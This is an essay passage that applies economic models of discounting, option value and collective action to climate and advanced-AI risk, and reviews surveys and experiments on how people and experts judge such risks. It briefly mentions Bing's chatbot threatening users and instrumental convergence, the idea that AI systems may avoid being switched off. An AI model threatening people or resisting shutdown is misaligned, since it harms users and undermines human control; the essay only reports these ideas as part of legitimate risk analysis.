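Economists usually base the discount rate on impatience and on the expectation that later generations will be richer, so that losing a dollar will hurt them less. Suppose people discount by 1% a year for impatience, expect incomes to grow by 2% a year, and think that a 1% rise in income makes an extra dollar worth 2% less. The discount rate is then 1 + 2 × 2 = 5%. If incomes stop growing, it falls to 1%. An adviser who applies 5% to climate damage is therefore assuming, among other things, that the damage will not stop economic growth.

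Pindyck (2006) writes in *Uncertainty in Environmental Economics* that at discount rates of 4% or more, it is very hard to justify almost any policy that costs money now and brings benefits only in 50 or 100 years. He also explains why uncertainty about the right rate should lower the rate used. Suppose 1% and 5% are equally likely to be right. The average present value of $100 received in 100 years is then about $19, the same as at a single rate of 1.7%. At the average rate of 3%, it would be only about $5. The effect is much smaller over short periods, and over ten years the equivalent single rate is 2.8%.

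Discounting also matters much less for a harm that may come soon. At a 5% annual discount rate, 100 units of harm in ten years still have a present value of 61, so a high discount rate is a poor reason to ignore a catastrophe that could happen within a decade.

### The value of waiting to learn

Even when a harm is close and large, it may be worth watching it for a while before spending money on it. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Arrow and Fisher, 1974) and *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) developed the idea for irreversible decisions, such as building on wild land.

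Suppose a government can build on a forest now or in ten years. Building now brings a benefit of 1 during those ten years. After that, the building is equally likely to be worth 10 more than the forest or 8 less, so on average it is worth 1 more. A planner who considers only the average expects a total of 2 from building now and 1 from building later, and so builds now.

But a planner who waits will find out which outcome is true. He will build if the building is worth more and keep the forest if it is not, for an expected gain of 0.5 × 10 = 5. Waiting is worth 5 to someone who will learn the truth and 1 to someone who will not, so the option value is 4. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula, in which E stands for the expected value:

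option value = E[value of the best choice once the truth is known] − value of the best choice based on averages.

This value of delay can never be negative, and it does not require the planner to dislike risk. But a planner who learns nothing by waiting faces the same choice ten years later. As Fisher points out, delay has this value only because the planner learns something in the meantime.

What people learn may also depend on what they do. Hanemann (1985) observes in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive over time whether or not anyone built on the land. Charlier, in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, considers the opposite case, in which only an irreversible commitment, such as releasing genetically modified organisms, brings new information. The argument for waiting can then disappear. AI developers can make a similar point, because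 much of what researchers know about how AI systems misbehave comes from building and using them. This is a good argument for trials that people can stop, but a much weaker one for releasing a system they might be unable to control.

In the forest example, waiting keeps the forest standing, but with carbon dioxide it usually meant continuing to burn fuel, which was itself the irreversible step. Someone could therefore use option value to argue for postponing either a limit on coal or a new coal plant.

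### When prevention is irreversible too

The economists Charles Kolstad and Robert Pindyck studied decisions in which the damage may be permanent and the money spent preventing it cannot be recovered. A power company that installs equipment to clean its smoke, for example, cannot get its money back if the smoke turns out to be harmless. The risk of wasting that money favours waiting, while the risk of permanent damage favours acting, and either effect can be stronger.

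In *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, Pindyck (2001) considers a hypothetical policy that costs $2 billion and stops 300,000 tons of pollution a year. Each ton does $20 of harm for every year it stays in the environment, and the discount rate is 4%. If 2% of the pollutant clears each year, the policy prevents $2.5 billion of harm, so it passes an ordinary cost-benefit test by $500 million.

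The government could instead wait ten years and learn whether the true harm is $10 or $30 a ton. If it is $10, the policy is not worth its cost, and waiting will have saved the money. After accounting for the extra pollution in the meantime, waiting is worth $87 million more than acting now. The table shows how this result changes with how fast the pollutant clears and the range of possible harm. The bottom row applies Pindyck's formula to a clearance rate of 0.5% a year, which he gives as the consensus estimate for greenhouse gases.

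| Share of pollutant that clears each year | Harm is $10 or $30 a ton | Harm is $0 or $40 a ton |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | Wait, by $87 million | Wait, by $506 million |
| 1% | Act now, by $162 million | Wait, by $341 million |
| 0.5% | Act now, by $328 million | Wait, by $231 million |

The average harm is $20 a ton in every case. The case for acting now is stronger when the pollutant clears more slowly. Greater uncertainty strengthens the case for waiting, because if the harm turns out to be zero, a government that acted immediately will have wasted the whole $2 billion. An adviser in 1979 who cited the width of Charney's range as a reason to wait was therefore not making an elementary mistake. Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that the irreversible cost of policy often matters more than irreversible damage.

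However, the government in Pindyck's example is certain to have its answer in ten years. In 2013, the IPCC was still giving the same likely range for climate sensitivity as Charney's group had 34 years earlier, 1.5 to 4.5°C. Pindyck also assumes that harm rises in proportion to pollution. If there is a tipping point beyond which the damage becomes catastrophic, and nobody knows where it is, governments have reason to act earlier and more strongly. But he admits that this does not tell a government how far to go, and asks whether countries should return to their 1930 emissions.

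The same theory counts against the American synthetic fuel programme of 1980. The plants would have been expensive and hard to use for anything else, and the carbon dioxide from them would have stayed in the air for centuries. Both kinds of irreversibility were reasons to postpone the programme until more was known.

### When waiting locks in the harm

A smaller example shows how the decision depends on timing. Suppose prevention costs 1, and there is a probability of 0.2 that the danger is real, in which case it will cause harm of 10. Acting now costs 1. Waiting reveals whether the danger is real, but if it is, there is a probability *q* that the harm is already unavoidable. Otherwise the government can still pay 1 and prevent it. The expected cost of waiting is

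0.2 × (10*q* + 1 − *q*).

If *q* is zero, waiting costs only 0.2 on average, because the government pays for prevention only when it needs to. The cost of waiting rises with *q* and reaches 1 when *q* is 4/9, or about 44%. Above that, acting now is cheaper. For a danger with probability *p*, harm *H* and prevention cost *C*, the threshold is

*q* = *C*(1 − *p*) ÷ (*p*(*H* − *C*)).

| Probability that the danger is real | Threshold for *q* if harm is 10 | Threshold for *q* if harm is 100 |
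|---|---|---|
| 5% | None: waiting is always cheaper | 19% |
| 20% | 44% | 4% |
| 50% | 11% | 1% |

Much of the argument over early warnings is about whether the danger is real (*p*) and how bad it would be (*H*). But people who agree on both can give opposite advice if they disagree about *q*. Schelling's confidence in 1980 that there was time to learn implied a low *q*, while Press's concern in 1977 about how long it takes to change energy sources implied that *q* could be high.

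Uncertain timing makes *q* hard to estimate, because the estimate depends on when the harm will become unavoidable, how long the remedy takes and how soon the evidence will arrive. Not knowing these things does not justify treating *q* as zero, as an official might. If *q* is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, its average is 50%, and the expected loss from waiting is 1.1. Acting at once then leads to a slightly smaller loss, even though the official does not know which figure is right.

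The risk from repeated short delays can also add up. Suppose each delay carries a 10% chance of locking in the harm, and each time officials expect the next study to settle the question, but it doesn't. After six delays, the chance that the harm is locked in is 47%. Each delay seemed to carry little risk when officials chose it, and their mistake was to keep expecting a clear answer. The date by which scientists expected useful climate predictions moved later in this way between 1965 and 1977.

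### Who gains from acting

In these examples one government pays for prevention and receives the whole benefit. When some people pay and others benefit, a society may fail to act even when acting is clearly worthwhile. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). Members of a large group share the benefit of a successful campaign whether or not they helped with it, so each has a reason to leave the work to others. A small group whose members each have a lot at stake can organise more easily.

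In the earlier example of a limit on coal, a company that would lose $100 million can profitably spend $1 million on lobbying if it thinks this will raise its chance of defeating the limit by more than one percentage point. Someone who would gain 50 cents from the limit would lose money by mailing a letter to support it.

Countries have the same problem. Suppose cutting a tonne of carbon dioxide costs $50 and prevents $100 of harm, spread equally over ten countries. A country that cuts a tonne alone pays $50 for a benefit of $10. If all ten cut a tonne, each pays $50 and gains $100. But each would do even better by letting the other nine cut, because it would gain $90 and pay nothing. This is free-riding, and it can block an agreement that would leave every country better off. The United States did not face this problem with ozone, because it expected its own benefits to far exceed its costs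 even if it acted alone.

AI companies may be in a similar position. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, described it to Gilson (2026) as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. A company that slows down gives up profit, but if its rivals carry on, the danger may be about the same. Each company may also believe that it is more careful than its rivals and that racing therefore makes the world safer, but they cannot all be right.

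Olson's account can understate the opposition to prevention. Coal and oil companies had the most to lose from limits on carbon dioxide, but almost everyone who heated a home, drove a car or bought manufactured goods benefited from cheap fuel. These benefits were as widespread as those of a stable climate, and they came immediately. AI's benefits are also widespread, reaching people who use it at work and patients who may one day receive medicines it helps to design. Nearly everyone has a stake in both fossil fuels and AI, so governments would have to persuade voters to give something up even if the companies stopped lobbying.

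### Collingridge's dilemma

Widespread use also makes a technology harder to change. The British scholar David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that people can easily change a new technology but cannot yet foresee its harms. By the time the harms are obvious, so many people and businesses depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

To include this effect in the two-period example, suppose *q* is zero, so that waiting never makes the harm unavoidable, but the cost of prevention rises from 1 now to *K* later. The government has a 20% chance of needing prevention later, so the expected cost of waiting is 0.2*K*. If *K* is above 5, this is more than 1 and waiting is a mistake, even though the government can always prevent the harm. If there is also a 20% chance that the harm becomes unavoidable, waiting is a mistake once *K* is above 3.75.

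Collingridge advised governments to favour choices that they could easily correct later, rather than ban new technologies until someone proves them safe. For an energy system, this might mean using several fuels and avoiding very large plants that need forty years to repay their cost. The advice is less useful where a single error could be permanent.

### Jones on how much risk to accept

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, applied this kind of reasoning to advanced AI. In his first model, AI raises economic growth from its usual 2% a year to 10%, but every year of using it carries some probability of killing everyone. He puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average yearly consumption. It is worth using AI for another year as long as

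yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ extra growth,

where the value of life is in multiples of yearly consumption. With a risk of 2% a year, the left side is 0.02 × 6 = 0.12, which is more than 0.10, so people should not use AI at all. With a risk of 1%, the left side is 0.06, so they should start. They should stop when they have become rich enough to value a year of life at ten times consumption, since they then have more to lose.

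In Jones's model, how long people should use AI depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra income loses its value as people get richer. If γ is 1, each doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, and people should use AI for 40 years. That makes them 55 times richer but carries a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, well-being has an upper limit no matter how rich people get, and they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have run a 4% risk of extinction. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up" and uses them only to show how the trade-off works.

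In his second model, people take the risk only once, when they start using AI. The table gives the largest extinction risk worth accepting for each benefit AI might provide. "Unlimited wealth" means that consumption immediately becomes infinite, and "longer lives" means that life expectancy doubles from 100 to 200 years.

| γ | 10% growth | Unlimited wealth | 10% growth and longer lives | Unlimited wealth and longer lives |
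|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

If γ is 2 or 3, even unlimited wealth is not worth much risk, because people are already fairly close to the ceiling on well-being. Jones finds the results for values near 1 unappealing, and much of economics uses higher values. Longer lives would justify far more risk than greater wealth, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra wealth does.

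In Jones's model, putting more weight on the future, by using a lower discount rate, can support either caution or haste. If AI brings unlimited wealth but not longer lives, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% when γ is 2. If AI also doubles life expectancy, the lower rate raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because the model counts the longer lives of all later generations.

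The 91% figure is a reason to doubt one of the model's assumptions. Jones treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. He acknowledges that many people think extinction would be much worse, and on their view the acceptable risks would be lower.

The model also omits the option of waiting until AI is safer, which Jones mentions as a possible extension. Suppose γ is 2, AI brings 10% growth without longer lives, and the risk is 4%. This is below the limit of 4.9%, so using AI at once is better than never using it. But with Jones's other numbers unchanged, waiting ten years is even better if it reduces the risk to less than about 2.9%. If AI would also extend lives, the delay would have to reduce the risk by more, because some people would die while waiting.

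The danger from AI could come before most of the benefits. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back economic growth, as weak links limit the strength of a chain. But someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, perhaps by hacking the financial system. If people face the risk at once but faster growth starts ten years later, the acceptable risk in the 2023 model falls from 4.9% to 3.3%.

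### Jones on how much to spend

Whether to use AI is a separate question from how much to spend on making it safer. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that companies will develop AI regardless. US government agencies typically value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual economic output per person.

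His main case assumes a 1% risk of extinction after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of this risk, and spending a full year of national output would remove half of the removable part. On these assumptions, the country should spend 15.8% of its output every year on reducing the risk. If the initial risk is only 0.5%, it should spend 8.3%. Neither figure includes any value for future generations.

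Jones then ran 10 million simulations with different values for the risk, the effectiveness of spending and other unknowns. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of output, and spending at least 1% was justified in about two-thirds of the simulations. But in a third of them the best amount was zero, either because the risk was very small or because spending did little to reduce it. In the main case, spending nothing is best if money is only a fifth as effective as Jones assumes.

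This is the weakest part of his calculation, because nobody has measured how much a billion dollars of safety research reduces the risk. He chose a wide range of possible values, and the average depends on that choice. He also compares AI with Covid-19. The United States gave up about 4% of its output in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he concedes that few people think 4% was the ideal amount. His conclusion is more convincing as a criticism of spending almost nothing than as an estimate of how much to spend. Shulman and Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies spending much more on preventing catastrophes, without special concern for the distant future.

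### How much evidence to require

Jones can calculate with made-up probabilities, but legislators have to decide how much evidence they need before acting. In the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI may advance so quickly that governments have to choose policies before they have strong evidence of its risks. Acting early may lead to useless or unnecessary rules, while waiting for proof may leave people unprepared.

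Some participants in the AI debate want a high standard of evidence for policy. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI safety bill in 2024, he said that policy must rest on empirical evidence. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors wrote that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before governments adopt "highly committal policy". Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think estimates of the probability of catastrophe from advanced AI are meaningless, because there are no past cases to calculate them from.

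Casper and colleagues, who quote all of them, reply that the available evidence is biased towards inaction. Companies decide what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report explaining why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Some harms are also harder to measure than others. Researchers can easily test whether a language model makes openly prejudiced statements, but subtle prejudice in its choice of words is harder to detect. There is also no record of a disaster that has not yet happened. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth.

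Their solution is to distinguish between two kinds of rule. Substantive rules, such as a ban on a certain use, limit what developers may do with AI. Process rules govern how developers work, for example by requiring them to register large models, report serious incidents or protect employees who reveal violations. Casper and colleagues accept that poor evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because these rules produce the missing evidence.

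The earlier example shows why this can work. Suppose *q* is 50%, so waiting has an expected cost of 1.1 and full prevention costs 1. Suppose also that a reporting rule costs 0.05 and gives enough notice to reduce *q* to 30%. Waiting then has an expected cost of 0.74, or 0.79 including the rule, which is less than either full prevention now or waiting without the rule. If companies filed reports that contained no useful information for regulators, *q* would stay at 50% and the rule would not be worth its cost.

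The two sides are closer than their language suggests. Bommasani and his co-authors asked for strong evidence only for highly committal policies, and they also called for AI companies to report incidents. Casper and colleagues object that five of the seventeen authors had industry ties that the article did not list. The article should have disclosed those ties, but they do not make its argument wrong.

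A more serious objection to process rules is that they may lead to heavier regulation. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the new information persuaded policymakers. That is too optimistic, because officials can misread information or overreact to it, as they did with swine flu in 1976. Still, the risk of such mistakes is a weak reason to keep officials uninformed.

In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price (2023) defends a low standard more directly, arguing that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it must be before people can safely ignore it. A hospital admits many patients with chest pain who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone who is having a heart attack is a much worse mistake. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments accepted a limited version of this principle, which covers threats of serious and irreversible damage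 for which there is no "full scientific certainty" (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000).

Critics reply that a low standard could justify acting on even far-fetched fears. If someone claims that a new technology might destroy the world, a one-in-a-billion chance multiplied by eight billion lives comes to eight expected deaths. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging, after a story in which a stranger talks someone out of his wallet by promising an enormous reward. Price answers that experts should judge which claims deserve attention, and that the probabilities they suggest for an AI disaster are far from tiny. This answer works only if the experts' probabilities are meaningful, which Narayanan and Kapoor dispute.

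Price also considers only the danger from AI, not its benefits. He suggests the risk of commercial flying, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a crude upper limit for the risk from AI. Jones's limit of 4.9% is almost half a million times higher because he includes the benefits. If we accept a low standard of evidence, we would also have to consider the fear that delaying AI will delay new medicines that could have saved millions of lives.

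One answer is to require more evidence for more expensive measures. If a disaster would cause 100 units of harm, a measure that costs 1 unit and would certainly prevent it is worth taking when the probability of the disaster is above 1%. A study that costs 0.01 units is worth doing if it improves the expected outcome by more than that. A far-fetched fear may therefore justify a few weeks of research, but a ban on a valuable technology requires much better evidence.

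## Experiments and surveys on how people and experts judge distant risks

The economists' models assume that decision-makers understand how a harm builds up and respond to new evidence. Psychologists have tested whether people do either, mostly with questions about climate and more recently about AI.

### The bathtub test

In *Understanding Public Complacency About Climate Change*, Sterman and Booth Sweeney (2007) gave 212 MIT graduate students a description of how emissions affect carbon dioxide in the air, based on an IPCC summary for non-specialists. The students read that people were emitting about twice as much carbon dioxide as oceans and plants removed. They then saw a graph in which carbon dioxide rises slowly to 400 ppm and levels off by 2100, and had to sketch the emissions and removal that would produce it. For the level to hold steady, emissions have to fall until they equal removal.

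84% of the students drew something physically impossible. Nearly two-thirds drew carbon dioxide levelling off while emissions stayed above removal, when it would keep rising, like water in a bath that fills faster than it drains. Many apparently assumed that emissions should have the same shape as the concentration. Three-fifths of the students had degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and most of the others had studied economics.

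People who make this mistake have a reason to wait, because freezing emissions once the damage appears would seem enough to them. In a 2007 survey, 54% of Americans favoured waiting or going slowly on emissions. Sterman and Booth Sweeney suspected that the mistake helps explain such answers.

Two later experiments make that explanation less certain. Sterner, Adawi and colleagues (2019), in *Knowing how and knowing when*, gave a multiple-choice version of the task to 214 people taking an online course on sustainability, and only 21% chose the right graph. In one group, only 26% chose the right graph, but 54% answered correctly when asked directly how emissions and uptake must compare for carbon dioxide to stop rising. A second group answered the same question about a bathtub, and its score rose from 17% to 70%. Most people seem to know the rule but not to notice that it applies to the graph.

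When a third group read a description of the bathtub comparison and tried the graphs again, its score rose only from 22% to 30%, which could be chance. Yet 93% of the participants who gave an opinion on policy wanted strong cuts immediately. People can evidently support cuts without understanding the arithmetic. Because nearly everyone in the course already agreed about policy, the experiment could not show whether the mistake makes other people complacent.

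Xie, Hurlstone and Walker (2018), in *Correct Me if I'm Wrong*, tried discussion instead. They tested 141 staff and students at an Australian university, first alone and then again after ten minutes of solitary reflection or online chat. Groups of four agreed on the right graph 75% of the time, while their members had chosen it 41% of the time when working alone. People who spent the ten minutes alone did not improve, and 80% of them wrote nothing down.

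Fifteen of the 20 groups chose the right graph, which Xie and colleagues credit to the exchange of arguments. But 15 groups already included someone who had chosen that graph, and 13 of them were among the groups that got it right. In those 13, the others may have just listened to the person who knew. The other two successful groups had no such member, which is better evidence that discussion itself helped. In this experiment too, choosing the right graph did not reliably predict which policy a person preferred.

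Misunderstanding accumulation is a poor explanation for the official decisions of 1979 to 1983. The scientists who advised the US government understood it, and some still recommended waiting.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Officials cited uncertainty as a reason to do nothing about carbon dioxide, so people who give warnings may be tempted to hide their own uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested whether admitting uncertainty makes people trust a source less. It reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total, including one experiment on the BBC News website.

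In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, the number of tigers in India or the rise in global temperature since 1880. Everyone saw a single estimate. Some also saw a range, and others also saw a sentence saying that the true figure could be somewhat higher or lower. They then rated their trust, with higher scores meaning more trust.

| What readers saw | Trust in the number | Trust in the writers |
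|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague sentence | 3.51 | 4.19 |

Only the vague sentence lowered trust by more than chance could explain. In the second experiment, that sentence again lowered trust in the number, but not in the source. Halving or doubling the range had no clear effect on how uncertain readers thought the figure was, so they may have reacted more to the presence of a range than to its size.

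This is encouraging for anyone who wants to give honest numbers, but the ranges in the experiments were narrow. The unemployment figure was uncertain by about 5% either way, and Charney's estimate of 3°C by 50%. The estimates in the experiments also concerned the past or present, while warnings about climate and AI are forecasts. Van der Bles and colleagues note that people generally dislike uncertainty when they make decisions about the future. Readers may trust a forecast with a wide range and still decide, as Schlesinger did in 1977, that it is too uncertain to act on.

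### Scientists who recommend policies

Some scientists avoid recommending policies because they fear that taking a position will make the public trust them less. John Kotcher and colleagues at George Mason University tested whether it does in the summer of 2014. According to The Conversation's *Can March for Science participants advocate without losing the public's trust?*, more than 1,200 Americans read a biography of a fictional climate scientist, Dr Dave Wilson, and one of his Facebook posts.

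Versions of the post ranged from stating a finding about carbon dioxide to calling for a particular policy. Eos' *Scientist Credibility Unhurt by Climate Advocacy, Study Suggests* reports that calling for limits on coal plants did not hurt Wilson's credibility, but calling for more nuclear power plants reduced it slightly. In a commentary quoted in *Public may be more accepting of advocacy* (2017), the scientist Simon Donner welcomed the result but cautioned that it was not "a green light" to say anything without thinking about the consequences.

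In *Controversy matters*, Beall, Myers and colleagues (2017) tested how the policy being recommended affects the credibility of the person recommending it. They showed 2,453 American adults a newspaper article by another invented Dr Wilson. In some versions he only described a danger. In others he also proposed either a mild law, such as signs about hand washing to prevent flu, or a controversial one, such as compulsory flu vaccination. The table gives the change in his credibility, on an eight-point scale, relative to the version with no proposal.

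| Topic | Mild proposal | Controversial proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Flu | +0.22 | **−0.38** |
| Marijuana | −0.05 | +0.17 |
| Severe weather | **+0.28** | **+0.26** |
| Climate change | **+0.29** | +0.01 |

Only the changes in bold are statistically significant. One of the eight proposals damaged Wilson's credibility and three improved it. What readers thought of his motives also mattered, especially whether he seemed to want to serve the public. This could be important for AI, where many experts work for companies that profit from the technology.

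Besides writing articles, scientists can endorse or join protests. Dablander, Sachisthal and Aron (2025), in *Out of the labs and into the streets*, described a climate protest to 2,856 American adults. In different versions, an environmental scientist was absent, endorsed the protest or took part, and the protest was either a legal march or civil disobedience that led to arrests. Taking part did not reduce the scientist's credibility, but his involvement did not reduce support for oil and gas drilling either. Dablander and colleagues had committed in advance to the prediction that his involvement would change opinions.

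Party politics seems riskier. *Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19* found that hearing about the journal *Nature*'s endorsement of Joe Biden for president lowered trust in the journal among Trump supporters and did little or nothing to raise it among Biden supporters.

These experiments tested members of the public, but scientists also worry about what their colleagues think. *Advocacy*, which draws on interviews with 47 climate scientists, distinguishes the fear of losing the public's trust from the fear that colleagues will doubt a scientist's objectivity. Callendar's difficulty in 1938 was with colleagues, and experiments on the public cannot show how a profession treats a member who speaks out.

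### Which warnings about AI change minds

Critics of AI risk advocates often argue that talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits, then rated their concerns.

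Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about present harms, which concerned them more throughout. The researchers do not appear to have wanted to defend existential warnings. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* points out that Hoes called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced the result. The experiments are good evidence that readers can worry more about one risk without worrying less about the other. But parliaments have limited time for debate, and the two subjects could still compete for it.

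In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked which messages about AI would lead people to act. They argue that warnings of extinction have not produced a lasting public movement because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and cannot picture themselves in the story. After testing messages on 1,063 people, they recommend talking about jobs, relationships and mental health instead. The research comes from organisations involved in campaigning and policy, and is closer to market research than to a neutral experiment. A message about jobs may also win support for protecting jobs but not for rules to prevent the loss of control of AI.

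Experts are harder to persuade. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), AI experts read short articles on AI safety. They mostly liked the articles, especially an extract from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Afterwards they seemed slightly more concerned, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

Such a result could mean that the articles were unconvincing, or that a study with one short reading and a few survey questions cannot detect a change of mind. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) can help separate these explanations. It mainly tests whether describing AI in human terms affects opinion. Participants answer questions, read a packet of articles and answer again, with one group getting a "Doomsday" packet about severe risks. If even that packet left opinions unchanged, the method would probably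 be too weak to detect subtler effects.

A live talk allows more time for argument but makes causes harder to identify. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of people before and after a Harvard book talk in March 2026. Attendees rated how likely they thought an AI catastrophe was, how confident they were and how much priority the problem deserved. There was no similar group that heard a different talk, so it is hard to tell whether this talk caused any change in their answers. The audience had also chosen to come, so any change might not carry over to people who would have stayed at home.

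### What climatologists expected in the 1970s

*Climate Change to the Year 2000*, published by the National Defense University in Washington in 1978, surveyed 24 climatologists from seven countries. They gave probabilities for different changes in temperature, and the organisers averaged their answers, giving more weight to those with greater expertise. The group thought the climate in 2000 would most likely be much like that of the previous thirty years, with slight warming more likely than cooling. They put the chance of a change between −0.3 and +1.2°C at four in five. The world warmed by roughly 0.4°C, well within that range.

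An official who read the survey could reasonably have concluded that climatologists did not know which way the temperature would go, but most journal papers on future climate pointed to warming. In *The Myth of the 1970s Global Cooling Scientific Consensus*, Peterson, Connolley and Fleck (2008) classified the papers they found from 1965 to 1979 that bore on future climate. They counted 44 that pointed to warming, 7 that pointed to cooling and 20 that were neutral. The warming papers made up 62% of the total and 86% of those that took a side.

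In 1970, Heffner made fun of two kinds of doomsayers, treating warnings of warming and cooling equally. Over the whole period, papers supporting warming outnumbered those supporting cooling by more than six to one. But many of the papers appeared after he wrote, and counting papers gives no extra weight to better evidence.

The survey and the count are consistent. Many of the papers examined carbon dioxide's long-run effect on the climate, while the survey respondents estimated the temperature 22 years ahead, when natural changes and reflective particles might still hide that effect. A climatologist could expect carbon dioxide to warm the planet and still give only a modest probability to noticeable warming by 2000. Anyone who used the survey to judge whether scientists accepted the theory would have underestimated their agreement.

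### What AI researchers expect

The Harvard researchers compared their audience with a 2023 survey that remains a standard source for AI researchers' views. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports answers from 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave such outcomes at least a 10% chance. Surveys in 2016 and 2022 had also found a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, so the typical answer hardly changed over seven years of rapid progress in AI.

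The wording had an even larger effect on dates. Respondents gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, but they put the 50% date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation at 2116. The two events are nearly the same, yet a minister could have quoted either 24 years or 93 years from one survey. AI has progressed faster since 2023 than many researchers expected, so neither date is a good guide to what respondents would say now.

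Field's survey of 111 AI experts helps explain why they disagree. He found two broad views, that AI is a tool people can control and that it is an agent they may not be able to control. Although 78% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would find some of the same things useful, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were the least familiar with such ideas.

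People may worry because they understand the arguments, or worried people may seek the arguments out while those who find the subject far-fetched never learn its terms. Field's reading test slightly favours the second explanation, because the articles barely changed anyone's mind, though reading a few pages is a poor substitute for months of study.

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for where experts' arguments diverge. They used language models to break down what guests said about AI in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview series mostly about science and technology. They then compared 9,182 pairs of optimistic and pessimistic arguments about existential risk. In 82% of the pairs, the two conclusions were incompatible. The models traced each disagreement to its roots, the points that would remain in dispute even if the others were settled.

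| Type of statement | Share of the arguments | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| What causes what | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| What will happen | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| What is true now | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| What is desirable | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Yann LeCun, an AI researcher, and Roman Yampolskiy both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun thinks the risk is overstated. He expects AI to improve gradually and thinks other AI systems can contain one that goes wrong. Yampolskiy thinks nobody can control a superintelligent system forever. He expects AI systems to rewrite themselves, and he thinks humanity would get no second chance. In the two-period example above, they would disagree mainly about *q*, the probability that the harm becomes unavoidable while people wait.

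Speakers often leave their values unstated, so a method based on transcripts could miss moral disagreements. Koçak and colleagues had the models fill in unstated premises, which reduces the problem but depends on the models inferring them correctly. They also cite an earlier project in which optimists and pessimists worked together for months and still disagreed widely at the end. That project also traced the disagreement mainly to forecasts and ideas about cause and effect. Xie's students could settle their argument in ten minutes because one of them could demonstrate the answer, which nobody can yet do for the control of advanced AI.

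The podcast's guests are also an unusual group, because Fridman chose them and is more likely to invite famous people with strong opinions than undecided researchers. The results are therefore a better guide to the public debate among prominent speakers than to views across the profession.

### Who counts as an expert

The choice of experts can determine a survey's results, as a comparison of Grace's survey with two older ones shows. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament with both AI specialists and superforecasters. In 2021 Rob Bensinger of MIRI surveyed 44 people who worked on long-term risks from AI.

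| Who answered | Median estimate | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 0.38% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| AI specialists in the same tournament, 2022 | 3% | AI causes human extinction by 2100 |
| Published AI researchers, 2023 | 5% | Extinction or permanent loss of power |
| People working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | 20% or 30%, depending on the question | A future far worse than it could have been |

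The rows don't all cover the same outcome, so they are only roughly comparable. But the first two groups answered the same question, and their medians differ by a factor of about eight.

It isn't obvious which of these groups to trust on AI risk. People who work on AI risk have thought about it most, but many chose the work because they were already worried. Other AI researchers know how the systems work, but they may have spent little time on the arguments about control, and their careers depend on AI. Superforecasters are good at forecasting in general, but they did worst at predicting recent AI progress.

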